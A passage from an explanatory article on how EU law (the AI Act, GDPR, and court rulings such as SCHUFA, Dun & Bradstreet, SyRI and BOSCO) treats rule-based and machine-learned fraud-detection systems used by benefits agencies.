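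Investigators who see the same explanation fifty times a week may stop reading it. An explanation that cites a section of the law can also sound like proof. In Michigan, the reason for a flag could be as simple as a mismatch between two records, yet the state reversed nearly half of the reviewed fraud findings in which staff had played a part.

An agency could settle the question with claims that both its rules and its model have flagged. Investigators would be randomly assigned to see the stored text, a SHAP list, a list of random variables or no reason at all. A second team would then check every claim fully, including those the investigators had dismissed, so that the agency could count both the fraud they missed and the legitimate claims they mistook for fraud.

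The test would need about 385 correct flags per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that a type of explanation raises the share of correct flags pursued from 50% to 60%. If 27% of flags are correct, that means roughly 1,400 flagged claims per condition, or 5,700 for all four.

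## What European law requires of rules and of black boxes

European Union law already requires agencies to give some explanations, even though experiments haven't settled which ones help. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data regardless of what software processes them. The AI Act of 2024 covers only software that counts as artificial intelligence, so its duties can apply to a readable statistical score but not to a hand-written rule that does more harm.

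### Which designs count as AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Recital 12, a passage in the preamble that guides interpretation, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give an example of an excluded system, a database search for all customers who bought a certain product last month, and Rule E-07 is much the same kind of search.

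Larger rule bases are harder to classify. The recital counts systems that reason from encoded expert knowledge as AI, and the Commission's examples include early expert systems for medical diagnosis. MYCIN would therefore qualify, although people wrote all its rules. The relevant difference is presumably that MYCIN chained rules together to reach a conclusion, while E-07 only tests three conditions. A benefits rule base with thousands of intersecting rules could be classified either way. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a comment by lawyers on the draft version, complained that the Commission had magnified the recital's contradictions.

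The guidelines are also confusing about readable models. They mention "linear or logistic regression methods" among things outside the definition, in a passage about software that speeds up or approximates mathematical optimisation, such as weather simulations and satellite bandwidth. The French benefits score probably still counts as an AI system, because the French fund trained it on labelled cases and the Commission lists fraud detection trained on labelled transactions as a typical AI system. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* objects to another exclusion, for systems that perform no better than a basic statistical rule. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can settle the matter.

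| System | Source of its criteria | AI under the Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule E-07 | Officials | No |
| DUO's risk profile | Officials in a workshop | Probably not |
| Expert system like MYCIN | Experts, with chained rules | Yes, according to the Commission |
| French benefits score | Logistic regression | Probably |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Explainable boosting machine | Yes |
| Rotterdam's model | Boosted trees | Yes |

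### Benefits and taxes

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, which Annex III lists by use. In the text reproduced by SpringLex (2024), one entry covers AI that authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The entry on credit scores exempts systems that detect financial fraud, but the entry on benefits has no such exemption.

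The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly count systems that flag possible fraud as high-risk. Their example is a system that searches benefit applications for signs of fraud and passes suspicious ones to a case handler. The handler decides whether the claim is fraudulent, but the flag can already lead to delay or suspension, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change the classification. Developers can exempt systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never systems that profile people, for example by estimating their risk from their income, family and housing.

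Tax authorities get much lighter treatment. According to recital 59 (in the Future of Life Institute's online edition), AI for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. Under the Commission's draft, a tax remission is not a public benefit. Systems that assess only companies are also outside the benefits category. The high-risk duties would thus normally apply to a five-line scorecard for housing allowance but not to a boosted-tree model that selects VAT returns for audit. A refundable tax credit is a borderline case.

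### Duties that start in 2027 or 2030

The developer of a high-risk system must use training and test data of adequate quality, document the system and design it for human oversight. A public body must assess the effects on fundamental rights before using such a system. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is consulting until January 2027 on a template for this assessment. Public bodies will have to send the results of their assessments to a supervisory authority.

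These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the EU adopted it in July 2026 in a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. The amended dates are in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

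| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of AI and the first bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new benefit systems |
| 2 August 2030 | The same duties for public authorities' existing systems |

An existing system must comply earlier if its design changes significantly after December 2027. Unless that happens, the French score, in use since January 2026, could run until August 2030 without meeting these duties.

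Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the authority must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't have to explain the model's whole calculation. National or EU law can restrict the right, which applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

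Suppose a score flags Anna K. and the agency asks for her payslips. The request alone probably doesn't affect her enough for Article 86 to apply. If the agency later reclaims €2,000, she has a much better case, but the agency could argue that it based the decision on the payslips, not the score. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To challenge this one, Anna K. would need the two earnings figures more than an explanation of the model.

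It isn't clear when this right starts. Article 86 is in a part of the Act that has applied since August 2026, and the delay to the classification rules and high-risk duties doesn't cover it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027.

### A harmful rule outside the Act

DUO's profile would probably fall outside the Act's definition because officials chose its criteria and points themselves, although nobody had properly tested the profile. Robodebt's averaging and the record mismatches behind Michigan's fraud findings would probably also have fallen outside it if an EU country had used them. The French fund's score would have to meet every high-risk duty, even though its weights are published.

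Under an article that the Omnibus added, the Act also lets AI developers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The safeguards include pseudonymisation, restricted access and deletion afterwards. This permission doesn't extend to the owners of hand-written rules. An agency with a profile like DUO's needs to test for bias just as much, but would have to find another legal basis for processing such data.

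Other laws reduce this gap because they apply however the rules were produced, whether in a workshop or by a regression. The GDPR, which the Omnibus expressly leaves intact, requires agencies to have a legal basis for processing personal data, keep the data accurate, and assess the impact of high-risk processing beforehand. Equality law prohibits unjustified indirect discrimination. Administrative law generally requires agencies to give reasons for harmful decisions and allow appeals.

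These laws eventually worked against DUO, but only after students had lost in court and journalists had exposed the disparity. These laws provide remedies for a harmful rule but are less specific than the AI Act about testing a system before use. A legislature could close this gap by requiring a random-sample test of any software that selects people for fraud checks.

### When a score becomes a decision

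Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It covers hand-written rules as well as learned models. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. A recital mentions fraud and tax evasion monitoring as a possible subject of such laws.

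In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number, a defence similar to public agencies' usual reply that their staff make the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan almost every time.

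The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank's action alone had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its score, and the bank could not have explained a calculation it didn't know. A benefits agency usually calculates the score and acts on it itself, so this gap doesn't arise. But the judgment makes it hard to argue that a human signature is enough when staff nearly always follow the score. The claimants in the pending French case rely on the judgment for this reason.

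A fraud flag raises the further problem that a check is not a refusal. The court has not decided whether being selected for one is a significant effect, and the answer probably depends on what the check involves:

| What follows the flag | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| An official examines the file and often drops the case | Probably not |
| The agency automatically asks for payslips and keeps paying | Doubtful, because the effect is small |
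| An inspector automatically visits the person's home | Arguable |
| The agency automatically stops or delays the payment | Probably, if the person needs the money |
| The system makes a fraud finding by itself | Yes |

Sweden's model for parental benefit was close to the fourth case because a high score automatically started an investigation and could delay payment. Amsterdam was closer to the first because an employee reviewed each flag before an investigation. Rule E-07 could move from the second row to the fourth without a change in wording if the agency began to suspend payments.

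### What the agency has to explain

When Article 22 of the GDPR applies, Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of the decision. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this means in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment.

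The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

The agency can easily provide this from Anna K.'s scorecard. It could write that she had 46 points, that the threshold was 45, and that she would have had 38 with her old bank account. Printing all 500 boosted trees would fail the test, but the agency could rerun the model with one fact changed and report the new score. The judgment therefore doesn't ban black boxes, but it makes a LIME formula risky as the only explanation, because an approximation may not describe the principles actually applied.

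A stored explanation like E-07's comes closest to what the court asked for, provided that it matches the current rule.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't simply refuse access on this ground. It must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically deny access whenever trade secrets are involved.

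Public agencies more often argue that explanations would help fraudsters. The GDPR allows legislators to restrict the right of access to protect taxation or social security, but only as far as necessary and proportionate. Withholding a threshold may meet that test more easily than refusing to reveal anything. If a flag leads only to a check that Article 22 doesn't cover, the agency may not have to explain the logic, though Anna K. could still ask for the data it holds about her.

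In an opinion piece published before the AI Act was adopted, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc asked what Article 86 adds if the GDPR already gives a right to an explanation. One answer is that Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It can therefore help people when an official made the decision but relied on a high-risk system, though it doesn't help anyone flagged by a simple hand-written rule.

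### Algorithms that revise themselves

In 2018, France used the GDPR's exception to let its administration take more decisions by algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, accepted this but set limits. An agency must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An algorithm can't be the sole basis for an individual decision if it can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval, or if the agency has to keep its working principles secret.

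The ban on self-revision concerns control of a model, not its complexity. Boosted trees that staff retrain and approve once a year don't revise themselves, though they would still be difficult to explain in detail. Belgian customs' model, which produces hundreds of new rules a day, would have trouble complying in France if it alone decided cases, but the limit probably wouldn't apply if it only selected shipments to inspect. The French benefits score has fixed weights, so this part of the ruling doesn't prevent its use.

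### SyRI and BOSCO

Courts have also dealt with systems that may have been simple enough to understand but that the government kept secret. The Dutch SyRI system combined data from many public bodies, including records of work, taxes, debts and benefits, to identify people who might be committing fraud. It produced risk reports on individuals, but the authorities didn't automatically inform them. The state maintained that SyRI merely compared existing records and used no deep learning. But it kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people could otherwise adapt their behaviour.

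In February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found that the law didn't strike a fair balance, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. The judges couldn't confirm the state's claim that the technology was simple. They left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but found that it had a significant effect on the person's private life. An agency can therefore lose in court over a flag that leads only to an investigation, even if Article 22 doesn't apply.

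The court objected to the secrecy in combination with weak safeguards, but did not require the state to publish every indicator. It might therefore have upheld a better-designed law that provided for independent inspection. The court also warned that SyRI could lead to discrimination, since the authorities had used it only in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

Spain's BOSCO program is a clearer example of hidden rules. It checks whether applicants qualify for a discount on their electricity bills, using conditions set out in public regulations. Civio, a Spanish transparency foundation, found that the program was turning down some people who qualified, and asked for the source code in 2018. The government refused, citing intellectual property and security, and two lower courts agreed. In September 2025 the Supreme Court overturned their decisions and ordered the government to give Civio the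 code.

Publishing the regulations had not been enough, because a program can depart from the rules it is meant to apply. Swartout had warned that a program and its explanation can similarly diverge. An outsider who has the code of a rule-based program can compare each condition with the law. The code of a boosted-tree model would be much less useful without the trained trees and data to test them on.

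BOSCO decides who is entitled to a discount, under conditions that were already public. The ruling therefore gives only limited support for publishing the criteria that trigger a fraud check, which a government has a stronger argument for keeping secret. Civio won under the law on access to public information. The AI Act probably doesn't cover BOSCO because its rules are hand-written, even though it performs a task that the Act lists as high-risk.
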